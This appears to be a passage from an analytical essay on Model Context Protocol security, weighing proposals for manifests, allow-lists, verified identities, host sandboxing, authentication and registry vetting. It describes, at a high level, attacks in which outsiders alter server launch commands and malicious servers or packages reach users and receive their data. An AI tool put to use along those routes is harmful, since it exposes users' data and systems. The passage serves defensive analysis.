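According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO defends the design by arguing that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing an npm package, and that teams should treat the two alike. getcommit.dev's *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental* uses the same comparison to support OX, because npm, PyPI and Docker Hub have adopted or are adopting controls like those OX proposed.

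OX's changes would help most when an outsider can alter a launch command, as in the attacks on Flowise and Windsurf. They would help less when a user installs a malicious package with an ordinary command. A manifest could name that package accurately, and a list of permitted programs would probably have to include npx and uvx, which start many legitimate servers. Verified identities would make attacks easier to trace, but a criminal could use a stolen or fake identity.

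The maintainers are right that a protocol can't be used to monitor what a program does on someone's computer, which is a reason for hosts to confine local servers by default. The current guidance recommends this but doesn't require it. Users are the least able to take on the responsibility, because they usually don't see the code or the full text that reaches the model.

Some critics want stricter rules in the specification itself. The current version of MCP has binding rules on how clients handle questions from servers. Mohiuddin's statement that MCP has no binding security requirements, made in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, is therefore too strong for that version. The harder problem is making hosts follow such rules.

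Commentators also disagree about the July 2026 revision, which removed protocol sessions. Callahan argues in a Forkast article that this shifts more security work to individual developers, while Akamai counts the end of protocol-level session hijacking as an improvement. Both can be true, but the change does little about malicious servers, whose operators don't need to steal a session to receive a user's data.

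Stricter logins have a similar limit. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the rules. Better authentication keeps strangers out of a server, but users can still connect securely to a server that is itself malicious.

### Would vetting close an open system?

The maintainers want to keep the official registry open and let other catalogues moderate more strictly. An open registry lets an unknown developer publish a useful server without waiting for approval. Mandatory review would cause delays and cost money, and false alarms would do the most harm to small developers who can't easily dispute them.

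Hosts can still treat servers differently even though the official registry is open. Zhao and colleagues suggest levels of trust, with official or signed servers trusted more than community ones. A host could offer reviewed servers by default and allow others only in a sandbox, after a clear warning. Developers could still publish freely, and users could still install unreviewed servers.

Strict vetting of registries would not have stopped MIOU, which reached users through GitHub's search. As long as people can copy a server from any web page into their settings, vetting can't keep unvetted servers out of the ecosystem or protect every user.
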